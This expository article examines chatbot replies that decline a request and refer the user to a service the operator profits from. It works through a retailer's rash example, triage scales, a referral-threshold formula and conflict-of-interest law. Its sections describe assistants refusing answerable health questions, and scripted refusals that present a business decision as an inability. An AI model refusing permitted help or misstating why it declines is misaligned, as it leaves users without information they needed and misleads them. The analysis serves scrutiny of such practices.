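# Safety refusals that send users to services the operator profits from

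## What a decline-and-refer reply consists of

A decline-and-refer reply is a chatbot's answer that refuses all or part of a request and directs the user elsewhere, such as to a doctor, a crisis line, a shop assistant or a paid service. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave, includes two examples. In one, a customer asks a company's chatbot about refunds, and it replies that only an in-store associate can approve them. In the other, a distressed user believes that television newscasters are targeting them. The model offers no theory about the newscasters, suggests seeing a clinician, and gives the number for the US crisis line, 988.

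OpenAI earns nothing from a call to 988, but other referrals make money for the company that runs the chatbot. In those cases, one short message contains both a refusal and a sale. The message leaves out most of the facts that determine whether it helps the user.

In an invented example, a retail chain with pharmacies runs a health assistant on its website. A customer writes that a rash on one arm has been spreading, and asks what it is and whether to see a doctor. The assistant replies, "I can't assess a spreading rash. You can see one of our clinicians by video today for $50."

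This exchange has five parts. In the request, the user asks for a diagnosis and for advice on urgency. The reply withholds both. The stated reason is that the assistant cannot assess the rash. The destination is the person, service, product or subscription to which a reply sends the user, in this case a video visit with the retailer's clinicians. The revenue link is any way the company running the chatbot earns money when the user goes to the destination, in this case the $50 fee.

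An assistant working from a typed description has good reason not to name the rash, but that reason does not apply to the question of urgency, which general advice can partly answer. According to advice published by the American Academy of Dermatology (AAD, 2024), over-the-counter medicine can treat some rashes. A rash that spreads rapidly, blisters, hurts, covers most of the body or comes with a fever needs medical attention, and trouble breathing or swelling of the eyes or lips may be an emergency. The retailer's assistant could have passed on all of this without assessing the rash.

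### Who decides each part

Three parties shape the reply. The developer trains the language model, the operator runs a chatbot for the public, and the user types the question. In the rash example, the operator is the retailer. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

The terms vary by source. OpenAI calls a customer who builds a product on its models a "developer", which would include the retailer. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, uses "operators" for those who make the chatbot available to users, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

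An operator shapes its chatbot mainly through the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which operators and users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegality.

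Under OpenAI's default rule for medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give information, stop short of the definitive advice that a licensed professional would best give, and recommend professional help where appropriate. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains that the usual cause is a brief drop in blood pressure, suggests standing up slowly, and lists the signs that call for a doctor. In another example, about buying a stock, OpenAI marks a reply as a violation because it says little more than that the model isn't licensed. By that standard, the retailer's reply about the rash is poor, but the retailer can override the default with a line in its system prompt. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products but only encourages other operators to provide it.

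The user makes the request, and the developer and the operator between them decide what the reply withholds. The model usually writes the stated reason, though an operator can script it. The destination can come from the model's training, as with an emergency number or the advice to see a doctor, but a $50 visit at this retailer appears in the reply only because the retailer put it there. The revenue link comes entirely from the operator. It is recorded in price lists and contracts, and the model may have no information about it.

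OpenAI's models may not pursue revenue or upgrades for OpenAI or other model providers as a goal of their own. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid ChatGPT plan, and the approved reply is that the free one may well be enough. The restriction does not cover an operator's income. In another example, a store called Acme instructs its chatbot to steer talk of competitors back to Acme's products, and OpenAI wants the model to comply.

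OpenAI justifies giving operators this latitude by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. That argument works if users notice the restriction. A customer who reads "I can't assess a spreading rash" could paste the same question into a rival chatbot, but would first have to suspect that the limit was the retailer's choice. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a rule that the model must not quietly apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, though the rule exempts instructions the operator has marked as confidential.

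### Four reasons for declining

A chatbot may decline because answering is dangerous, because it lacks the competence, because licensing law prevents it from answering, or because the operator has limited its scope.

Researchers have studied danger more closely than any other reason for refusing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. In about 70% of refusals, the models gave an ethical reason, a category that includes harm and illegality. They gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6%, and said they were unable to help in 1%. The models offered to help with another task or topic in 55% of refusals and supplied substantive information or resources in 39%. Neither figure counts referrals to outside services separately. Because the requests were chosen for being harmful,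 the shares are a poor guide to refusals of ordinary health questions, where models would probably cite inability far more often.

In the reply about the rash, the assistant claims that it lacks competence. This claim can be true of one task and false of another, and it can stop being true when the operator installs a better model or lets customers upload photographs. A developer or operator can test the claim by comparing the assistant's answers with those of clinicians, but the customer can't.

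Licensing law reserves certain work for people with a licence, and it has put growing pressure on chatbots. The Pennsylvania Department of State, in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), asked a court to restrain Character Technologies, which runs a service for conversations with customizable characters, from the unlawful practice of medicine. The Pennsylvania statute does not require the state to show that anyone was injured. In July 2026 CBS News, in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, reported on a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Other laws deal specifically with therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is meant to keep therapy in the hands of qualified professionals and to protect consumers from providers that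 include unregulated AI systems. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted seven states with such bans by November 2026.

State laws and bills differ on who carries the legal risk. California's AB 489, which Epstein Becker Green also describes, forbids both developers and deployers of AI systems from implying that a system's output comes from a licensed health professional. A New York bill, which the state Senate had advanced by March 2026, would make only operators liable. The lawyer Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that people could sue the company that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot if it gives "substantive" advice that only a licensed human may give. The company could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Companies that only license the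 underlying model to others would be exempt.

As Yolin points out, courts would still have to work out what "substantive" means. A cautious retailer in New York would therefore have a reason to refuse more than the law requires, to lower its legal exposure. If it also employed clinicians, it would have a second reason, because each refusal would bring a customer to its video service. An outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell which reason mattered more.

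The operator's chosen scope is the simplest of the four. OpenAI's example is a recipe app whose chatbot turns away a question about sports news and offers cooking tips. This does little harm, and a company has no general duty to build a chatbot that answers everything. Scope becomes a concern when the reply gives a different reason for declining. If the retailer's system prompt includes "do not discuss skin conditions; offer a video visit", the assistant may write that it "can't assess" a rash, and the customer will mistake a business decision for a technical or medical limit. Li and colleagues classified refusals by their wording, which is all that a transcript contains, so a study like theirs would classify this refusal as inability.

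### Five kinds of revenue link

The destination can earn the operator money in four ways, or in none. The table applies each to the rash example.

| Revenue link | What the reply offers | What the retailer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Own service | A $50 video visit with the retailer's clinicians | The fee |
| Own subscription | A monthly health plan that covers skin questions | A recurring payment, even in months without a question |
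| Paid partner | A visit with an outside telehealth company | A commission for each customer sent |
| Advertisement | A sponsored link to a skin clinic | The advertiser's payment |
| None | The customer's own doctor, a free nurse line or 911 | Nothing |

These arrangements differ in how much the customer can see. The customer can recognise the first from the words "our clinicians" and a price, but can't see a commission in the reply unless the operator discloses it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) based their tests on a hidden arrangement of this sort, using a system prompt to tell a travel assistant to favour airlines that paid commission. In one of their scenarios, which is close to the rash case, the chatbot could solve the user's task itself but can recommend a sponsor's service instead.

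A full answer to the rash question would also involve a commercial interest. The retailer has pharmacies, so an assistant that suggested an over-the-counter cream would be directing the customer to a product the retailer sells. The cream costs less than the visit. For the customer, that may be the only difference between the two, or it may matter very little if the rash turns out to be serious.

### Changing one part at a time

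Keep the wording of the retailer's reply fixed and change the facts around it.

If the customer's rash has spread slowly over two weeks and nothing else is wrong, a video visit with a clinician is a reasonable next step. UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system, also advises people to have slowly spreading rashes examined, and suggests a primary care physician. If the rash appeared within the hour and the customer's lips are swelling, the same reply could do serious harm. UCLA Health tells people to call 911 immediately for a rash that develops and spreads quickly, for shortness of breath, or for swelling of the face or throat, because these can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The AAD's advice on rapid spread is less urgent, listing it as a reason to seek medical attention. Under either organization's advice, where the customer should go depends on how fast the rash is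 spreading and whether there are other symptoms, and the retailer's assistant replied without a question about either.

If the reply gave a short list of emergency signs and a note that some rashes respond to a pharmacy cream, and only then offered a visit, the customer could judge whether the visit was worth $50. The retailer would still make some sales, though probably fewer.

The same wording can give a true or a false reason for declining. The retailer may have tested its assistant on descriptions of rashes, found it unreliable, and told it to stop assessing them. Or the assistant may have done well in testing, and the retailer switched the function off after the video service opened. Only the company's internal records would show which happened.

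The value of the recommended service depends on the customer's other options. A same-day video visit at $50 may be the best care available to a customer in a remote area who has no regular doctor. But if the customer's insurance covers a walk-in clinic across the street, the video visit is more expensive and provides worse care, since a clinician on a screen cannot touch the skin or take a sample.

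Finally, the retailer could remove the revenue link by running the video service at a loss, as a benefit to the community. The customer would get the same clinician at the same price, so the medical value of the referral would not change. But there would no longer be a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest such as income could distort a judgment that someone else relies on. A referral that earns money can still be sound. The AAD represents dermatologists, and its advice on rashes ends by directing readers to its search tool for finding one, but that doesn't make its list of warning signs less useful.

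In all these versions, the decision to decline and the choice of where to send the user need to be judged separately. Whether the assistant should decline depends on what it can do reliably, what harm a wrong answer would cause and what the law forbids. Whether the referral is right depends on how the recommended service compares with the user's other options in speed, price and quality of care. A reply can get one right and the other wrong. For example, an assistant is right not to diagnose a customer with swelling lips, but wrong to offer them a video visit. Refusing to list the emergency signs for a rash is wrong even if the assistant recommends an excellent, inexpensive clinician.

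Money can distort both the decision to decline and the choice of where to refer the user. Steering means shaping a refusal or referral to serve the operator's revenue when the user's interest calls for a different reply. It is easier to suspect in the choice of destination, where a price or brand name may be visible. But a retailer that earns $50 only when its assistant declines also has a motive to make it decline more often, and checking the quality of the clinicians would not show whether the retailer had done so.

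## Medical triage and the duty to refer

Judging whether an assistant declines or refers too often requires some idea of how often it should. Medicine has worked on that question for decades through triage, which means sorting people by how urgently they need help and what kind they need. Nurses do this when patients arrive at an emergency department, paramedics do it at the roadside, and telephone nurses do it from a caller's description. They can underestimate how urgent a case is (under-triage) or overestimate it (over-triage).

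### How a triage scale works

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A nurse assigns a level by asking up to four questions in a fixed order.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or an emergency drug. A patient who does, such as someone who is unresponsive or has anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction), is level 1. Otherwise, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. A patient whose condition could easily get worse, who has suddenly become confused, or who is in severe pain or distress is level 2.

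After ruling out levels 1 and 2, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the department will need before it can admit, discharge or transfer the patient. Any number of blood tests count as one resource, and an X-ray counts as another. Physical examinations, tablets and repeat prescriptions don't count. Patients who need two or more resources are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level.

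On this scale, a customer with a rash, swollen lips and trouble breathing would be level 1, and one whose rash needed only an examination and a tablet would be level 5.

Nurses often assign the wrong triage level. The handbook cites studies in which they chose the correct level 59% of the time, and another in which they answered the high-risk question correctly about 43% of the time. It also describes errors that have little to do with medical skill. When a department is crowded, nurses tend to rate patients by the beds available, and colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient. The fifth edition dropped wording that had encouraged this. Under the handbook's rule, the level reflects the patient's current risk regardless of conditions in the department, and staff should not use it to improve performance figures such as the time from arrival to a scan. Crowding is the hospital's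 concern, as revenue is a retailer's, and the rule is meant to keep it from influencing the judgment of how sick a patient is.

### Why the two errors carry different weights

Paramedics must decide which injured people to take to a specialised trauma centre and which to take to an ordinary hospital, and trauma care has numerical targets for both possible errors. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients who go to an ordinary hospital, and over-triage as the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries who go to a trauma centre unnecessarily. The targets are at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage.

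The targets differ because the two errors cause different harms. Under-triaged patients are more likely to die, while over-triage uses up scarce beds and staff. Lowering one rate usually raises the other, so trauma systems accept many unnecessary trips to avoid missing a few serious injuries. If 100 of 1,000 injured people are seriously hurt, a system exactly at both limits would miss 5 of them and send 315 of the other 900 to a trauma centre unnecessarily, or 63 unnecessary trips for each missed patient.

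Real trauma systems exceed the ceiling for under-triage, the more serious error. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found under-triage rates of 14% to 34% and over-triage rates of 12% to 31%. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that in 2023, no trauma team met 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%) on arrival. Of those 254, 38 died, 36 of them over 64. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives a looser Dutch ceiling of 10% for under-triage and concludes that no trauma system covering all hospitals meets either ceiling with acceptable over-triage.

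Better triage criteria help, but the gains can fade. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) followed 281,268 injured patients in one regional system. Under-triage fell by 15.2% as soon as new criteria came in, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years.

A chatbot that sends some healthy people to a doctor is doing what a careful triage system does. But a trauma system has a reason to limit over-triage, because needless trips take up its own beds and staff time. When a retailer's assistant sends a healthy customer to the retailer's own clinic, the customer pays for an unnecessary visit and the retailer earns a fee.

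### What makes a referral legitimate

In the United States, some of the most detailed rules on sending patients elsewhere are in the federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986. It covers hospitals that have an emergency department and take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Most US hospitals meet both conditions. The law, which appears in the US Code as *Examination and treatment for emergency medical conditions and women in labor* (2017), requires these hospitals to screen anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for care. If staff find an emergency, the hospital must either stabilise the patient with the staff and facilities it has or arrange an appropriate transfer.

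The hospital may not delay screening or treatment to ask about insurance or payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explains in *You have rights in an emergency room under EMTALA* that staff can ask about insurance at check-in as long as this doesn't delay care. The assistant in the rash example brought up the price before the urgency.

The transfer rules show how much a referral can involve. A physician must certify that the expected medical benefits of transferring an unstable patient outweigh the risks, unless the patient asks in writing to be moved. Another qualified professional may sign instead after consulting a physician. The receiving hospital must have room and agree to take the patient. The first hospital must send the relevant records, use qualified staff and suitable transport, and give whatever treatment it can in the meantime. It stays responsible until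 another hospital has taken over. Under the 2017 text, a physician can be fined up to $50,000 for misrepresenting the patient's condition, or for signing the certificate when they knew or should have known that the benefits did not outweigh the risks.

Clinicians who decline to help can also break the law. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, most penalties against individual physicians under EMTALA, the US emergency care law, involved on-call specialists who declined to see or treat emergency patients with urgent conditions. It lists severe weather that keeps the specialist from reaching the hospital among the acceptable reasons for not responding.

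Outside emergency care, the related offence is patient abandonment, which means ending care that a patient still needs without giving them enough notice to find someone else. Clinicians may decline work for many good reasons, including a lack of the right skills, but they must leave an existing patient with a realistic way to get care. An appointment next week would not be enough for someone in immediate danger.

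### Deriving the referral threshold

A rule for when to refer can be based on the different weights of the two errors. Let p be the chance that a user has an illness that needs care, C_o the harm from a needless visit (over-triage), and C_u the harm from a missed illness (under-triage).

If the user goes, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_o, because the visit is needless only when the user is well. If the user stays at home, the expected loss is p × C_u. Referring is better when

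p × C_u > (1 − p) × C_o,

which rearranges to

p > C_o / (C_o + C_u).

Suppose a needless visit costs $50 and a missed illness costs $4,950. Referring a user to a doctor is then reasonable once the chance of illness reaches 50 / (50 + 4,950), or 1%, even though 99 in 100 users at that threshold are well.

Now suppose the referrer earns a margin m on every visit, whether or not the user is ill, and counts it alongside the user's costs. The expected loss from referring falls by m, and the rule becomes

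p > (C_o − m) / (C_o + C_u).

With a margin of $40, the threshold drops to 10 / 5,000, or 0.2%. For a user with a 0.5% chance of illness, the expected loss is $24.75 from staying at home and $49.75 from going, so the user should stay at home. The referrer subtracts the $40 margin from the loss from going, gets $9.75, and refers the user. If the margin reached $50, the threshold would be zero and the referrer would send everyone with any chance of illness.

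A referrer that loses money when the user leaves makes the opposite error and refers too few users. An app might do this if it earned advertising revenue for every minute of conversation. A loss of $50 makes m equal to −50 and raises the threshold to 100 / 5,000, or 2%. A user with a 1.5% chance of illness should be referred, but this referrer would keep them talking.

EMTALA addresses hospitals' financial incentive to turn patients away. A hospital can lose money on an uninsured patient, and if it took that loss into account, it would be too reluctant to treat the patient. The law has no matching rule against treating profitable patients too readily.

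A margin also weakens the case for asking questions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are ill, and 8 of the ill and 92 of the well answer yes to a question about warning signs. Under the 1% rule, the 100 who say yes should go, because 8% of them are ill. Only 2 of the 900 who say no are ill, or about 0.22%, so they should stay at home. Sending all 1,000 would cost users $49,500 in needless visits. Sending only those who said yes would cost $4,600 in needless visits and $9,900 in missed illness, or $14,500 in all. But a referrer with a $40 margin has a threshold of 0.2%, so it would send both groups and has no financial reason to ask.

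These results depend on several assumptions. The first is that the referrer knows p, which in practice it has to estimate. The second is that users can only go or stay at home, and do as the referrer advises. If a user would have seen their own doctor anyway, the loss from failing to refer is smaller than C_u. The third is that the costs are the same for everyone, although $50 matters more to someone who is short of money. The last is that the visit always catches the illness. If it caught only half of cases, the original threshold would double to 2%, which matters for conditions that a clinician can't judge well by video.

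The formula also assumes that the referrer gives a dollar of its own income the same weight as a dollar of the user's loss. A referrer that gave its income half that weight would have a threshold of 0.6%. One that ignored the user's losses would refer whenever it earned anything. The formula describes an incentive, and only evidence on actual referrals can show how far people act on it. A later section covers that evidence.

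### How accurately chatbots triage

Many people already use chatbots to help decide whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

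OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 960 prompts within days of the launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, whether friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble with insurance, transport or work. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

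In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home (64.8%), it recommended seeing a doctor, but never going to the emergency department. Insurance and other barriers to care did not significantly change the advice. This fits the norm that payment should not determine the advice, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

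The first figure drew the most attention but is the weaker of the two, because all 64 emergency responses came from four case descriptions covering only two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no under-triage errors in a separate set of 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis.

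The answer format also affects the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same case descriptions, without the variations, through six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time when they followed the original instructions and picked a letter. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50%. It fell to 21% when the models answered those same messages with a letter. The scorers, which were also language models, classed every under-triaged prose answer as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But most of these answers told the patient to be seen that same day, and often to go straight to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or symptoms came back. The clinician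 who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

This makes 51.6% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. According to the health care research firm Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI similarly objected that people normally ask follow-up questions and add context. But a conditional plan helps only if the patient checks the reading or notices the symptom, and a test that ends after one reply can't show whether they would.

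The evidence of over-triage is more consistent for OpenAI's models. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 models on 45 real cases that people had described in an online community, asking about each case ten times. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the newest model tested and since replaced, gave 217 wrong answers out of 450, 216 of them too urgent. No model correctly identified more than 48% of the cases that people could have handled at home. The set contained only two emergencies, so it provides little evidence about under-triage. Taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers raised accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

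None of these models was instructed to sell anything, so a high referral rate is weak evidence of steering. It could also hide steering, because an operator that profits from referrals could leave an overcautious model as it is. A fairer test would give the same model the same cases with and without a revenue link.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of cases. Three chatbots over-triaged only 5.3% to 7.3% of the time in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on questions about breathing problems. Under-triage was 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1, and in high-risk cases it rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of its cases were emergencies, so sending everyone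 to hospital would have scored 50%.

Comparisons with older triage software are limited and don't clearly favour the older tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of older tools that mostly follow fixed rules, reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small 2025 comparison, the online symptom checker of Britain's NHS 111 service missed one of five emergencies. ChatGPT and Gemini identified all five, but each over-triaged a kidney infection.

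Operators can reduce these errors. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system in which a language model picks the relevant nursing guideline and works through its questions. The first question answered yes determines the advice. The system was right in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for a language model asked to triage without the guideline. On a subset of 50 cases, the system was right 98% of the time and a panel of five nurses 94.4%. Over-triage on that subset fell from as much as 50% to at most 2%. The tests used written notes rather than live callers. Even so, an operator that says its chatbot can't judge urgency should have to explain why it hasn't tried something similar.

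A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to when it should defer to a clinician. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot triaged 112 psychiatric cases and rated its confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency.

Tests on written cases also leave out the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone chose the right course 56.3% of the time, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Every group tended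 to underestimate the urgency.

Part of the problem was that users left out information the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely. In another case, two users sent similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may ask better questions.

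### Where the comparison with triage fails

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which compared two AI tools with ESI levels from hospital records, notes that the triage nurses had vital signs and direct observation, which the tools lacked. Missing information can make a chatbot refer more people. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health sent a patient with a mild sore throat to a doctor in 81% of responses when it had only the symptoms, and in none when the message also included a negative strep test and a normal blood count. Across all the cases that needed only monitoring at home, the over-triage rate was 95.3% without test results or examination findings and 34.4% with them. Missing information can therefore be a legitimate reason for a chatbot to refer many people whom a nurse would send home.

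The ESI also sorts people who have already reached a hospital, whereas a chatbot, like a telephone nurse, helps people decide whether to go. Neither can examine the patient, so both have to rely on questions. A chatbot can ask them at almost no cost and with no other callers waiting, so it has less excuse than a busy nurse for skipping the ones about warning signs. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, only 37% of prose answers contained a direct question to the patient.

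Chatbots also rarely transfer users in the way EMTALA requires hospitals to transfer patients. Naming a clinic does not confirm that it has room, and linking to a booking page does not tell the clinician what the user has described. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing whether chatbots ask key questions first and leave a handoff that can enter supervised care. A retailer that owns both the assistant and the clinic is well placed to provide such a handoff, because it could confirm the appointment and, with the customer's consent, pass on the conversation. That would be a real advantage over sending the customer to an unconnected doctor.

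EMTALA applies to hospitals. It bars them from delaying screening to discuss payment, but it doesn't stop a retailer's website from quoting a price before asking about symptoms. Abandonment normally requires that a clinician has already taken on the patient, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's operator owes its users a similar duty of care. Digital Health Insights reported that the US Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance on some AI health software on 6 January 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health launched, but didn't directly address consumer chatbots.

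## Conflict of interest and the professions' rules on referral

Doctors and lawyers have long faced the same conflict of interest as a retailer that earns $40 whenever its assistant refers someone. A doctor may own the scanner that a patient needs next, and a lawyer may collect a fee for referring a client to a colleague. In the United States, some of these payments are federal crimes, while others are legal as long as the client receives written notice.

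The term "conflict of interest" is newer than the problem. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, found that no ordinary English dictionary seems to have listed it before 1971, and the professions still use it in different ways.

### Two definitions

Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes an influential definition from 1993 by Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard. In a conflict of interest, professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest is usually money, but can also be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend.

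Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, stresses that most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, and Thompson does not consider it more corrupting. The 2009 version of Thompson's definition refers to circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk" of undue influence, judging from experience of similar cases. A US Institute of Medicine committee adopted similar wording in a report published by the National Academies, but extended it to professional "judgment or actions".

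The philosopher Michael Davis made judgment central to his account of conflict of interest. According to *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, Metapsychology's review of a book Davis co-edited, a person has a conflict when a relationship requires them to exercise judgment on another's behalf and they have an interest "tending to interfere" with doing so properly. Judgment here means making a decision that no fixed procedure can settle, so competent people may reasonably disagree. A clerk reading from a price list, for example, doesn't exercise judgment in this sense.

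Davis, in *Commentary On Taking a Position of Influence*, applies the idea to an engineer who is applying for a grant when a university invites them onto the committee that awards it. The engineer might mark rival proposals too harshly without meaning to, or too generously by trying too hard to be fair. Davis concludes, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve."

This complicates the referral formula, which treats the margin as a known sum that lowers the threshold by a known amount. If Davis is right, a well-meaning referrer can't correct for the margin just by subtracting it, because they don't know how much it influenced them.

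Davis's definition also helps to locate the conflict in a chatbot. Suppose the retailer uses the system prompt to instruct the assistant to offer a video visit in reply to every question about skin. The assistant then exercises no more judgment about visits than the clerk does about prices. The person at the retailer who wrote the instruction exercised that judgment. Thompson similarly argues that in hospitals money can distort a general policy as easily as a decision about one patient, and that the policy may escape scrutiny even when colleagues review individual decisions.

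### Why a conflict is not yet wrongdoing

A doctor who owns a laboratory and orders only necessary tests has a conflict of interest but has done nothing wrong. For Thompson, the circumstances create the conflict, whether or not the money changes any decision.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply even to honest doctors. Thompson gives two reasons for not investigating each doctor's motives instead. The investigation would be intrusive, and it would usually fail, because a medical decision involves several considerations and the doctor may not know which one mattered most. Thompson also argues against judging only the quality of the decision, because patients often can't assess it and experts may be able to do so only after the harm has happened.

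Lawyers take much the same view. Davis and Johnston report that all lawyers sometimes face conflicts, and that the profession censures those who take on a client without dealing with the conflict properly.

The philosopher Thomas Carson is stricter. He argues that conflicts of interest are wrong unless something justifies them, and that allowing an avoidable one is ordinarily wrong. The retailer's conflict is avoidable, since nothing forced it to connect its assistant to a paid clinic. Thompson would accept some conflicts that serve the primary interest. For example, a trial's results may be valid only if the treatment's inventor helps design it. By Thompson's standard, the retailer would have to show that the connection gives customers care they would otherwise struggle to get.

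A conflict of interest differs from bias, which is an actual distortion of judgment. A conflict makes bias more likely, but bias can also have causes unrelated to personal gain, such as a memorable recent case. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes much of the problem to unintentional bias, in which people who profit from recommending something recommend it more often while sincerely believing they are being objective.

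Bribery involves a deal in which someone pays for a decision, but a conflict of interest can exist without one. A doctor who owns shares in a laboratory has such a conflict even if nobody there has ever asked for a referral.

In ordinary selling, the buyer and seller also have opposing interests, but the seller has not agreed to exercise judgment for the buyer. A shop assistant who praises the store's own skin cream is selling, while a pharmacist who tells a customer which of two creams suits a rash is giving professional advice, and has a conflict of interest if she earns a bonus on one of them. The retailer's chatbot may both sell and advise in the same conversation.

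Thompson grades conflicts by how likely the secondary interest is to distort a decision and how much harm would follow. The likelihood rises with the size of the gain relative to normal income, the closeness of the financial tie and the decision-maker's freedom to choose. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone independent reviews it. A $50 fee is trivial for a retail chain, which suggests a mild conflict. But a single system prompt instruction affects every customer who asks about a rash, and there may be no independent review of the refusals.

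### Bans on paid referral

The strictest US rules forbid the financial arrangement or the referral itself. Congress passed the physician self-referral law, usually called the Stark law, in 1989. Self-referral means sending a client to a service in which the referrer has a financial stake. Under the law, as published in the Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Certain Physician Referrals*, a doctor with such a stake "may not make a referral to the entity" for certain services that Medicare would pay for. A stake held by the doctor's immediate family also counts. The stake can be ownership, investment or, according to CMS's *Physician Self-Referral*, a compensation arrangement.

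The basic ban applies regardless of the doctor's intentions. Medicare will not pay for the service, and whoever collected money for it must refund it. The statute adds penalties of up to $15,000 per service for people who knew or should have known that the claim was improper, and up to $100,000 for each scheme to get around the ban.

The anti-kickback statute, part of the U.S. Code's *Criminal penalties for acts involving Federal health care programs* (2018), makes it a felony to "knowingly and willfully" offer, pay, solicit or receive "any remuneration" in return for referring someone for care that a federal health programme may pay for. The maximum penalty is a $100,000 fine and ten years in prison. *Fraud & Abuse Laws*, a guide from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), notes that rewards for referrals may be acceptable in other industries but are a crime in these programmes.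 Remuneration includes free rent and expensive hotel stays.

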